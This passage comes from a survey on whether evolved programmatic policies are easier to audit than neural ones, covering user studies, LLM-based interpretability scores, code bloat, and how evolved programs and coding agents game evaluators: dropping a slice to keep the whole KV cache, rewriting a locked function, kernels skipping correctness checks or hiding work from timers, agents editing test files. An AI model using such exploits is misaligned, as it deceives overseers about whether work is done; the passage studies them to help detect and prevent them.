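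Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) tested only 15 people in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. The task was cart pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each participant received a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules) and a small neural network, and worked out what each policy would do in five situations. The researchers had made the network easier to work through by limiting its weights to two possible values and removing the non-linear steps between layers.

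The participants rated the tree and the list as clearly more interpretable and usable than the network, and they finished faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up, so poor presentation of the network probably doesn't explain the result. Silva and colleagues report ratings and times, but not how often the participants' predictions were right.

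*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 19 machine-learning practitioners compared four kinds of policy for the video game Pong. They judged whether they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reasons. The researchers' own method, which turns a neural network into a short Python program of nested if-statements, got the highest ratings. These ratings are opinions about how clear the policies seemed to specialists who very likely knew the game. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that the study was limited and that future ones should include people outside machine learning.

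They offer better evidence of understanding elsewhere in the paper by editing a program and checking whether its behaviour changes as they expected. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that a policy can learn to watch the paddle instead. One of the six tests in their program relied on the paddle in this way. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and the edited program played as well as before. Its performance also held up in a version of the game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. However, the researchers had an advantage because earlier work had shown that Pong policies make this mistake.

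In November, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) described the largest and most recent of these studies. Fifty participants each worked out what a decision tree that imitates a neural policy would do in four situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and ratings of trust.

A participant could get every answer right and still learn nothing about how the policy plays. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none of them has a stated meaning. One path through the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then checks features 7 and 11, and ends at action 7. When the researchers had a language model explain that decision, it answered that the policy took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. The explanation is accurate but doesn't mention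 ghosts, pellets or walls.

In the tree that Qian and colleagues produced for a spacecraft-landing game, each test has a physical meaning because the inputs are quantities such as vertical speed and rate of rotation. For example, the tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending fast enough and not rotating too far one way. A pilot could disagree with that rule, but not with the rule about feature 13, because nobody knows what that feature refers to. The two trees have the same form, so the difference in how well a person can understand them comes entirely from the inputs.

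The program people read can also differ from the policy that runs. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to a depth of three to make them readable, but the performance figures come from the full trees. An auditor who approved the printed version would have approved a different policy from the one that was tested.

The studies support only the claim that people find small trees and rule lists easier to trace than networks, and like them better. None of the studies used an evolved program of the kind FunSearch or AlphaEvolve produces, and none required participants to find a fault or say under what conditions the policy would fail, as an auditor must.

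### Language models as substitute readers

Studies with programmers are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the human reader with a model. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, devised a score called LINT. One language model receives a program and explains it in ordinary language, without jargon or a line-by-line account. Another checks that the explanation keeps to those rules. A further model, which sees the explanation but not the program, then tries to write the program again. The score measures how closely the behaviour of the new program matches the original:

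$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi} B\big(\pi,\ R(E(\pi))\big)$$

*E* is the model that explains the program π, *R* is the model that rebuilds it, *B* compares the behaviour of the original and rebuilt programs, and *n* is the number of programs. Because language models' output varies between attempts, the researchers had *R* rebuild each program five times and kept the best result.

They first tried it on ten ordinary programs, such as one that computes factorials, and on ten deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for obscure code. The ordinary programs scored 1 and the unreadable ones scored 0. They then took 20 policies that a search algorithm had written for a strategy game and added lines that had no effect on behaviour.

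| Version of the policies | Rebuilt policy takes the same action | Rebuilt policy gets the same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84% |
| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49% |

In the last row, with 23 useless lines in the program, the explanation was no better than a policy picked at random from the same set, which took the same action as the original 73.3% of the time. The search that produced c12 left ten useless lines in a program of about 25 lines without anyone trying to obscure it, though they were simpler than the ones in this experiment.

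LINT can catch an explanation that sounds good but omits an important condition, because the program produced from it will behave differently. Bashir and colleagues point out that the test can still mislead in both directions. A language model may know a game better than the people who need the explanation, or it may fail on a programming language that is unfamiliar to it but that those people use every day. They also warn against using the score as a target for the search, since the models might then pass the program along in a form that people can't interpret. They still regard studies with people as the best evidence.

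The score also doesn't measure whether anyone knows why a program works. If one model described c14's subtraction in plain words and another rebuilt it correctly from that description, the program would get full marks, even if the threshold of about 20 was never mentioned.

Researchers who study language models use similar substitutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates how useful an explanation of a model is by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs with the help of the explanation. The two models have the same architecture, so some explanations may help the second model but not a person.

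### Size and running time

An easier approach is to measure the policy itself. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* is by much the same team as the Pong study. It builds on a distinction that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton drew within simulatability, between how hard it is to work out one decision and how hard it is to read through the whole policy. A person who traces one decision in a tree reads only one path.

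A tree can be easier than a network to follow for a single decision but harder to understand as a whole. Take a balanced decision tree with 127 tests. Any single decision takes only seven comparisons, but to know the whole policy a person has to read all 127 tests and 128 outcomes. A network with two inputs, two layers of four units and three outputs has 47 numbers. Every decision uses all of them, so working one out by hand takes far longer than with the tree, but there is much less to read. Lipton likewise argues that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. Kohler and colleagues write that, for tree policies from earlier research, a person can always list the rules that led to a decision, but the deep trees are too large for anyone to do the computation themselves.

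The researchers measured the difficulty of one decision by the time a computer takes to make it, and the difficulty of the whole policy by its size in bytes. They trained about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small networks, to imitate neural networks on control problems, simulated robots and video games. They then rewrote the policies as plain Python in which every arithmetic step is visible. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements however many parameters they had, because much of the computation was hidden in library code.

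No type of policy was best on every task. On the spacecraft-landing problem, a small network best balanced performance and simplicity by either measure, while on Pong a tree did. The number of inputs mattered most for the time measure. On the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, none of the small policies reached the target score, so an engineer would have had no successful simple policy to audit.

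Later authors sometimes drop these qualifications. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) calls its trees quantitatively interpretable because they are small. It also states that studies with people have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. It cites Lipton among its sources, but he argued that whether trees are more interpretable depends on which kind of simulatability is meant.

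Size and running time capture part of what makes a policy hard to follow and are easy to compare across thousands of policies. But they measure only how much work it takes to trace a policy. The Ms. Pac-Man tree would have the same size and running time if its 16 inputs were distances to ghosts and pellets.

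## How long and tangled do evolved programs become?

The Borg function and c12 are short enough to study line by line, but many evolved programs are not. Their length depends partly on what the search rewards, and an evaluator that returns only a score does not reward shorter programs.

### Why code grows when only the score counts

A child program with an extra line that does nothing scores the same as its parent and is just as likely to become a parent itself. Deleting a line is riskier, because the score falls if that line mattered. Over many rounds, harmless additions survive more often than deletions.

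Special cases can also raise a program's score. Suppose an evaluator averages the score over 20 workloads and a program handles one of them badly. An if-statement that recognises that workload and treats it differently raises the average, even if its condition is irrelevant outside the evaluator. A more general rule might score as well with less code, but the evaluator gives no extra credit for that, and such a rule is usually harder to find.

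In classical genetic programming, which changes programs by random mutation and recombination, programs keep growing without scoring any better. Researchers call this bloat, and they encountered it long before language models wrote the edits. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the traditional remedies, such as preferring the smaller of two programs when their scores tie, adding a selection round based on size after the one based on score, and limiting how deeply a program can nest.

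Bloat still occurs when language models write the programs. Zhang and colleagues found that average code length rose over the generations when nothing limited it, and that redundant logic also slowed the search. Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, saw a similar rise with older models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better on bin packing and on finding the minimum of an unknown function, but worse on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some of the added complexity was therefore useful rather than bloat, but it still makes a program harder to audit.

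### What 121 recorded searches show

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset built from 121 searches that produced 10,672 different programs. The searches covered four program-evolution frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks, and each ran for 100 rounds. Six tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and use Python. The other ten come from AtCoder programming contests and use C++. The researchers kept every program's code, score, prompt and parent, so they could compare each child with its parent and rerun individual steps.

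On the mathematics tasks, the median best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. At those ratios, a 90-line program with 20 constants would grow to about 120 lines and 34 constants. The contest programs kept roughly their original length and number of constants.

These figures don't support the view that evolved code always bloats, but they come from fairly short searches. The median final program was only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests, because most rounds went into dead-end branches. Growth of a third over six edits is about 5% per edit, so a search that kept finding improvements could produce a much longer program.

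An auditor has to read the whole final program, which may be long even if it grew little during the search. The contest programs started out so large that their searches used about 2.8 times as much prompt text as the mathematics searches.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports program lengths in lines instead, which is more useful here because the framework often starts from a trivial function. The analysis covers three runs on each of three mathematics tasks, all with one open-weight model.

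| Task | Median change in length per edit | Accepted edits that added no lines | Typical program | Best programs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 32 circles in a square | +15 lines | 35.6% | 181 lines | 167 lines |
| Spacing 16 points evenly | +4 lines | 45.2% | 146 lines | 215 lines |
| Improving a bound in an inequality | +16 lines | 37.1% | 186 lines | 250 lines |

Assumpção and colleagues found no consistent evidence of uncontrolled bloat. In circle packing, the best programs were slightly shorter than the typical one, and length had almost no correlation with score. On the other two tasks, the correlation was positive but modest, at 0.17 and 0.33, and the best programs were 47% and 34% longer than the typical one. An engineer who picks the top scorer on such a task will tend to have more code to read. The researchers suggest making brevity an explicit goal of future searches.

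### What extra constants do to a reader

The number of constants in EvoTrace's mathematics programs grew faster than the number of lines, and changing numbers was the most common kind of edit. One edit, for example, changed four constants in a program that places points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The program uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse positions readily at first and more rarely as a "temperature" falls.

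| Constant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 35 | 25 |
| Steps per run | 250,000 | 280,000 |
| Starting temperature | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cooling rate | 0.99992 | 0.99993 |

Annealing programs usually multiply the temperature by the cooling rate at every step. If this one does, the final temperatures are

$$0.15 \times 0.99992^{250000} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-10} \qquad 0.12 \times 0.99993^{280000} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-10}$$

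The two versions therefore cool to almost the same point. They differ most in total work, which falls from 8.75 million steps to 7 million. A reader who saw four new numbers would have to do this arithmetic to see how little the cooling had changed.

The comments don't help much. In both versions, the comment beside the cooling rate reads "slightly slower cooling", which compares it with an earlier program that a reader of the final code never sees. The same edit also deleted the program's final phase. The score rose by 0.067, but nobody can tell from this edit alone which change caused the increase.

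An engineer can sometimes work out why a constant has its value, as with the thresholds in c12. More often, the only way to find out whether a constant matters is to vary it and rerun the evaluator. Six constants with five values each give 15,625 combinations, so an auditor will usually test the constants one at a time and may miss effects that appear only when several change together.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run matched lines deleted from the program's ancestors, usually about five rounds earlier. In one run, the line that set the cooling rate to 0.99992 was deleted and restored twice. The share of such lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The paper's main text counts only exact copies, but an appendix also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies may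 be below 30%.

Because the search can restore deleted lines, a line's presence in the final program is weak evidence that the program needs it. The line might have been absent if the search had stopped five rounds earlier. Restoring a line doesn't make the program longer than it was before the deletion.

### How the model and the edit format change the code

Programs evolved for the same task can differ greatly in length. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three frameworks on ten problems from computer systems research, including cloud scheduling and load balancing. They used two language models and ran each combination three times.

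| Grouped by | Average length of programs |
|---|---|
| Framework: OpenEvolve | 262 lines |
| Framework: GEPA | 406 lines |
| Framework: ShinkaEvolve | 458 lines |
| Model: Gemini 3 | 289 lines |
| Model: GPT-5 | 461 lines |

GPT-5 wrote longer programs, with many helper functions and checks for unusual cases, while Gemini 3 wrote minimal ones. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may be different now. On some tasks, program length differed even more between frameworks. On the task of placing language models on shared processors, OpenEvolve's programs averaged 73 lines and ShinkaEvolve's averaged 385.

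The edit format may explain part of this. OpenEvolve's settings allowed only diffs, in which the model specifies the lines to replace, while ShinkaEvolve had the model rewrite the whole program 30% of the time. But the frameworks also differ in how they choose parents and what they put in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the format's effect.

EvoTrace makes a cleaner comparison, but on only one contest task. When the model wrote diffs, 20% of the changed lines were old lines that had come back with different numbers, compared with 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time. Diffs seem to encourage tinkering with constants, but they don't guarantee small edits. Assumpção and colleagues' framework also uses diffs, and on each task at least 86% of its edits replaced more than four-fifths of the code the search could change.

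Longer code sometimes performed better. In GEPA, GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 on every task that required three or more techniques, using three to four times as much code. But on a network-control task in ShinkaEvolve, GPT-5's complex programs contained memory errors that Gemini 3's shorter ones did not. Cheng and colleagues conclude that length alone does not predict performance, but they recommend filtering out overly long programs.

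They also report that they readily understood the evolved solutions in all their case studies and could identify the main ideas. But the main ideas can leave out much of a solution, as they do for one of these, a policy for running a job with a deadline on rented machines. Cheap "spot" machines may be unavailable, and the provider can take them back at any time, while full-price machines are always available.

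The best published policy compares the job's progress with where it should be by now. If the job is behind, the policy uses a cheap machine when one is available and a full-price machine otherwise. If the job is on schedule, it generally uses a cheap machine or waits for one. The evolved policy saves about 6% more on average. It records when cheap machines have been available and estimates how long they last. When time runs short, it keeps the job on full-price machines until cheap ones have been available for long enough.

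That description is easy to follow, but it isn't enough to predict a decision. To predict what the published policy will do, an engineer needs only the job's current situation, but the evolved policy also requires the lock's position, a timer and the whole record of availability. Two jobs with the same progress and deadline can get different machines because of what happened hours earlier. A line count doesn't measure this dependence on past events, and a short program that stores information about the past can be harder to simulate than a long one that doesn't.

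The printed code is also abridged. For example, it calls functions that set the margins for locking and unlocking but does not show them. The core of an evolved load-balancing rule from ShinkaEvolve takes about ten lines in print, but that framework's programs for the task averaged 489 lines. A program's main idea can be simple even when most of the code an auditor has to approve is outside the part that expresses it.

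All of these programs are small parts of larger systems. Cheng and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the frameworks still struggled with problems that needed coordinated changes to several modules. They expect the frameworks to handle such changes as they mature, and they list how to keep the resulting code interpretable as a topic for future research.

### Ways to keep programs short, and what they cost

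The mildest remedy is to prefer the shorter program when scores are equal. This never sacrifices any score, but it also can't remove a special case that adds a tiny amount. FunSearch had such a preference, and c12 still ended up with ten useless lines. A stronger remedy subtracts a penalty for length:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{number of lines}$$

When λ is subtracted from the score for each line of code, deleting a useless line raises the result by λ, and a ten-line special case survives only if it adds more than 10λ to the score. Choosing λ is difficult because code for a rare emergency adds little to an average score, so a heavy penalty can remove lines that an auditor would want to keep.

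A fixed limit avoids this choice but has to be low enough to affect program length. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, OpenEvolve's limit was 60,000 characters, or about 1,500 lines of 40 characters, far longer than the average program. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 30 lines for their evolved selection operators, which decide which candidates become parents in an evolutionary search for formulas that fit data. The prompt stated the limit, but language models don't always follow such instructions, so the researchers also made the search consider score and length together.

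Under their method, one program dominates another if it scores at least as well and has no more lines. A 25-line program that scores 0.80 dominates a 40-line program with the same score. Neither dominates a 60-line program that scores 0.82, because the longer program scores higher. The search penalizes dominated programs, especially those that closely resemble the programs that dominate them, and keeps the highest-ranked programs. Short programs therefore stay available as parents even when a longer one scores higher.

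Zhang and colleagues detected no loss of performance from controlling program length. They report that it made the search more effective and the code easier to interpret, and their best operator outperformed nine designed by experts. However, they tested it on only one kind of component, and a 30-line limit would hurt performance on a task that needs 200 lines. Their method picks the final program by score alone, so an engineer who would accept a slightly lower score for half the code has to make that choice separately.

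Another approach is to let the search design the program's structure and have a conventional optimizer tune the constants. Pelleriti and colleagues tried this on 36 programs taken from the middle of their searches. A language model picked the constants worth tuning, typically six, and software moved them into a labelled block at the top of the file. The researchers then tuned them with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new set of values based on earlier results, with a limit of 24 evaluator runs per program.

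Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The researchers compared the tuned program with the best one from the entire original search in 15 cases, and it did at least as well in 13. In the most extreme case, the full search scored 0.521 and the tuned mid-search program scored 0.886. On mathematics tasks, then, an engineer can often stop the search early, tune the constants and lose little or no score. Stopping early keeps out whatever later rounds would have added to the program. A reader can also see all the tuned numbers in one place, though nothing explains why they have those values.

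Van Stein and colleagues studied a framework that builds this separation into the search by prompting the language model to expose every tunable value as a parameter. On the travelling salesman problem, the framework found a near-optimal program within the first 20 evaluations. Exposing every value makes the parameter lists longer, and these also take effort to read.

Engineers can also prune a program after the search by deleting parts and rerunning the tests, as Nikoleit and colleagues did. Pruning doesn't lower the test score, but it takes time. Zhang and colleagues' evaluator took hundreds of seconds per program. At five minutes a run, testing the deletion of each line in a 30-line program takes two and a half hours. This would still miss some useless lines that can only be removed in pairs, such as one that adds a quantity and another that subtracts it.

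The bigger risk is that automatic pruning will delete code for cases the tests leave out. Suppose an engineer had added a line to the Borg function to handle jobs that request no CPU, and the test workloads contained no such job. Deleting the line would not change the score, so pruning would remove it and bring back the division by zero. Before pruning, engineers need to add tests for the rare cases they care about, or mark the lines that have to stay.

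## Does reading the code reveal that a program games its evaluator?

Gaps in an evaluator also affect which programs the search finds. The search keeps whatever scores well, and the evaluator checks only what it was written to check, so a program can score well without doing its job. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an early example. GenProg, a system that repaired software by genetic search, had to produce code that sorted a list. The evaluator checked only whether the output was in order, and the program returned an empty list, which is always in order.

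A program can evolve to game its evaluator without anyone intending it. Sometimes an edit skips some of the work, and if the evaluator does not penalise that, later programs inherit the trick. A language model can also write tricks that random edits would rarely produce. Bäuerle and colleagues describe such exploits as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. In one case, the program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it.

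A program can also game an evaluator that tests a condition only at certain points when the condition should hold everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this with verifiers that tested requirements such as positivity. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every point checked, even though it breaks the requirement by falling to −1 halfway between them.

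Anyone who reads that formula and knows the requirement can see the problem at once. The argument for readable code is that an exploit has to be somewhere in the text, whereas the neural scheduler Decima's trick of putting off large jobs showed only in its behaviour. But a reader still has to notice the exploit, and the documented cases give some idea of how often that happens.

### The cache-eviction programs that kept everything

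When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache that can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved such policies with the OpenEvolve framework. Each candidate scored the tokens and returned the positions of those to keep. The evaluator then measured how well a language model answered long-prompt test questions with the reduced cache.

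In two of four runs, the best policy scored 95.6 when it was supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The best genuine policy scored 84.6 at that setting. The researchers found 95.6 suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with the whole cache, so they added a probe to see which tokens the two policies kept. Both were keeping all of them. The researchers then examined the code and found the cause in a single line.

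That line should have called a standard function, `argpartition`, and then taken the last *k* positions with the slice `[-k:]`. The function reorders the positions so that the *k* highest-scoring tokens come last. Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the policy may keep two. The function returns an order such as 2, 0, 4, 3, 1, and the slice keeps tokens 3 and 1. An edit had removed the slice, so for a prompt of 4,096 tokens the policies returned all 4,096 positions instead of about 490.

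The evaluator never compared the number of positions with the budget, so a program that compressed nothing was scored as if it had compressed the cache almost perfectly. Poudel and colleagues restored the slice and reran the two policies, which then scored 68.2 and 27.0. They also changed the evaluator to reject any answer of the wrong length.

The researchers had kept the editable part of the program small so that people could audit it. An engineer who knew `argpartition` and was checking whether the policy respected its budget could have found the fault in seconds. But an engineer reading for the general idea could easily have missed it, because the line is missing only five characters and still looks like it selects the top *k* tokens. The researchers became suspicious because of the score, then confirmed their suspicion with the probe. Both methods would have worked as well on a neural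 eviction policy. Reading the code then showed the researchers the exact cause and an easy repair, which let them find out how well the rest of each policy worked.

The same exploit recurred in a longer run of 1,500 rounds, although this time the researchers had marked the selection function as off limits and left only the scoring function open to edits. At round 1,073 the best program scored 90.70, about half a point below the researchers' own best policy. By round 1,264 a new best program scored 95.61, again matching the full cache. The researchers inspected it and found that the search had rewritten the selection function and dropped the same slice. They instead reported the program from round 1,073, which did not use the exploit and which the search had discarded.

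The function was locked only by comments marking which part of the file was editable. OpenEvolve applied edits outside that part just as it did inside, and its standard prompt did not tell the language model that the markers existed. An auditor who trusted the markers and read only the editable part would have missed the exploit. Comparing the file with the original would have revealed the change to the locked function, without anyone having to understand the code.

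### How other exploits came to light

Cheng and colleagues mention four more exploits from their experiments with evolved systems code.

| Task | What the program did | What the evaluator did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing load across a language model's experts | Gave 97% of the experts zero weight | That every expert had at least one copy |
| Placing models on shared processors | Deleted the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on | That the limit was still in force |
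| Sending data between clouds | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% | That all the data arrived |
| Coordinating several AI agents | Bypassed a stage of the evaluation | That every stage had run |

In the load-balancing task, the experts are specialised parts of one large model. The program decides how many copies of each expert to run and which processors to run them on. The evaluator measured balance as the average load per processor divided by the highest load on any processor. That ratio is 1 whether four processors handle 1,000 tokens each or 30 each, so a program can get a perfect balance score while leaving nearly all the tokens unprocessed. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

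They do not report how they noticed any of the four exploits. A 90% fall in cost would make most engineers suspicious before they read any code. They found the evolved solutions easy to understand, but this does not show that they found the exploits by reading the code.

Reading did play a part in a case from February 2025. Sakana AI had announced an evolutionary system that wrote GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the speeds. The company then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels. It is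 unclear from either account whether the reading or the failed measurements came first. Outsiders needed access to the kernels to examine them, and the claimed speeds gave them a reason to look.

### What a reader can see without the evaluator

The largest collection of known exploits comes from GPU kernels, and some are easy to see in the code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several that a language model wrote while being trained with reinforcement learning to produce fast kernels. Although this was not program evolution, the output is still source code. One program ran a custom kernel and ignored its result. Another put its fast version in a branch that never ran, and a third called the standard library and passed the answer through a kernel that did nothing. A reader can find all of these by tracing the returned value back to the lines that produced it.

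Other exploits make sense only to someone who also knows how the evaluator works. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing and still passed. The evaluator had just computed the correct answer for comparison, and when the kernel allocated memory for its output, it could receive the same block with the correct answer still in it. A reader would see that the kernel computes nothing and would reasonably expect it to fail. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) notes that a kernel can also pass this way if it leaves only part of its output unwritten, which would look like an ordinary bug.

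Some exploits look like good engineering. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found programs that sent work to a second queue on the processor, where the evaluator's timer did not record it. Others saved their answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. Programmers often use extra queues and saved results to make code faster. Here they were exploits because of where the evaluator placed its timer, so a reader would need the evaluator's code as well as the program's to recognize the exploits.

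### Language models as readers

A search can produce thousands of programs, so some researchers have a language model look for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper that does this. After a candidate passes the evaluator, a second agent inspects its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags cannot become parents.

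Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. The second agent flagged 16.6% of the programs from GPT-5.2-codex when the model could consult a database of earlier attempts, and 7.8% when it could not. The agent flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1-codex-mini. They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but their evidence comes from two models, one task and two runs per setting. They also give no error rates for the second agent, so it may have flagged some legitimate programs and missed some exploits.

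Without the second agent, GPT-5.2-codex's best recorded score was above 10 billion. Nobody needs to read the code to reject that. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, which is 1, so the radii *r* must satisfy

$$\sum r \;\le\; \sqrt{26 \sum r^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

For the runs without the second agent, the researchers discarded every score above 3. They write that detection helped the stronger model, but the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without it. On this task, the cut-off did as well as the second agent. However, the cut-off would not have caught an exploit that scored 2.64, just above the best human result of 2.634.

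EvilGenie, the benchmark from Gabor and colleagues, offers better evidence because people checked the flagged programs. Three commercial coding agents worked on 154 hard programming-contest problems in folders where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers compared three ways of catching exploits:

| Method | What it found | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Seven were exploits and three were shortcuts that did not solve the general problem | The other four were honest attempts. Three more shortcuts passed every test |
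| GPT-5 reading the final code | 10 of the 12 known exploits among 308 submissions | Three false alarms and two misses |
| Detecting edits to the test files | One agent that deleted or changed the test script | Its solutions were correct anyway. Answers copied into the program leave the test files untouched |

Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an error in its test cases. GPT-5 had the problem statement and the code but not the tests, so a program written to match the faulty test looked like an honest mistake. Human readers with the same information could easily miss the same cases.

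This is the strongest evidence that reading can find exploits, not just explain them, but it has limits. People mainly reviewed submissions that some method had flagged, so there may be more misses than the two they counted. The programs were also contest solutions, and the judge was told what kinds of cheating to look for. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5 missed the same share of exploits on more complex tasks but raised false alarms 4.6% of the time, compared with 1% here. They also cite research in which such judges did much worse on large codebases. Long evolved programs may well be more like those codebases than like contest solutions.

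Finding technical errors by reading code is difficult too. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana's follow-up to its kernel system, language models read kernels to check for particular types of error. They were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors.

### Closing the gaps before the search

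Engineers can also make exploits harder to write. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite the whole file than when it could only replace chosen lines. The deleted memory limit and the missing data both came from full rewrites. They recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing from the file any code that the search doesn't need to change.

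This works only if the software enforces the limits. Cheng and colleagues assume that code outside the editable region is safe when the model submits limited edits, but Poudel and colleagues report that the search used such edits to change a locked function outside that region. They propose adding about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the region's markers, and a sentence in the prompt to tell the model about the markers.

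Another defence is to let the program change anything and then overwrite the parts that matter. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) evolved code to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. When a candidate runs, their evaluator replaces its training data, test data and test length with the evaluator's own. It also replaces the candidate's loss function, which measures the model's errors, and locks the masks that control which words the model can see. This prevents the search from finding even a legitimately better loss function.

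*SOL-ExecBench* counters saved answers by testing programs on several sets of random inputs and clearing the processor's cache before each timed run. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* adds an automatic code check that, before anything runs, rejects programs that contain no kernel of their own, leave all the work to a library, or alter the timer or the evaluator. The researchers also tell the language model not to cheat, but they do not count this as enforcement. The code check is a narrow form of reading, possible only because the candidates are source code.

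AlphaEvolve's interface instead has a language model check the evaluator set-up before a search starts, looking for weaknesses that have led to exploits in the past. Bäuerle and colleagues found that this caught common problems early, but that new exploits still appeared during the searches, and one mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

### Finding an exploit and explaining one

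In the cache-eviction case, which has the clearest record, the researchers read the code because a score looked wrong. In the Sakana case, the claimed speeds were extraordinary. In the other cases, there is no record of an engineer discovering cheating by reading an evolved program with an ordinary score. The judges in EvilGenie came closest, but they worked on contest problems and had a list of tricks to look for. Readable code helps a great deal once somebody suspects an exploit, because an engineer can trace a strange score to a particular line and fix it. Engineers can't do this with a neural policy, although they can still change its training or add limits around it.

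Tests on new cases can find suspicious programs of either kind. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared scores on tasks that coding agents could see with scores on hidden ones. The visible score improved without an improvement in the hidden score in 73.8% of the GPU-kernel optimisations and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm-design tasks. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures also include programs that do the task but only on the scored cases. An auditor can distinguish those from programs that cheat by reading the code, but not from the scores alone. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the kernel experiments, but had no consistent effect on the algorithm-design tasks.

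Source code also makes some exploits possible that a neural policy could not attempt. An evolved program that runs in the same process as its evaluator may be able to redefine the length of a list, catch an error or replace a timer, none of which is possible for a network that only outputs a score for each machine. Part of the benefit of reading the code is therefore catching exploits that arise from using code in the first place. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the program in a separate process and checking only its outputs.

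The known cases probably overstate how reliably odd scores reveal exploits, because exploits with believable scores are the least likely to be discovered. If an eviction policy had kept 20% of the cache when its budget was 12%, it might have scored a few points above its rivals and passed for a modest improvement. A careful reader could have caught the violation by comparing the code with the budget, and a one-line check on the length of the output could also have caught it.

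## Do evolved programs perform as well as neural policies, in new conditions too?

A program that does its task as intended may still do it worse than a neural policy. If so, choosing the program for its readability would mean more crashes or wasted machines. Two studies compare the performance of evolved control programs and reinforcement learning on the same simulated tasks.

### Evolved programs against PPO

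Both studies use Lunar Lander, in which a policy must land a small spacecraft on a pad. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers, such as the craft's height, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. Both studies compare evolved programs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy can change in one round of training.

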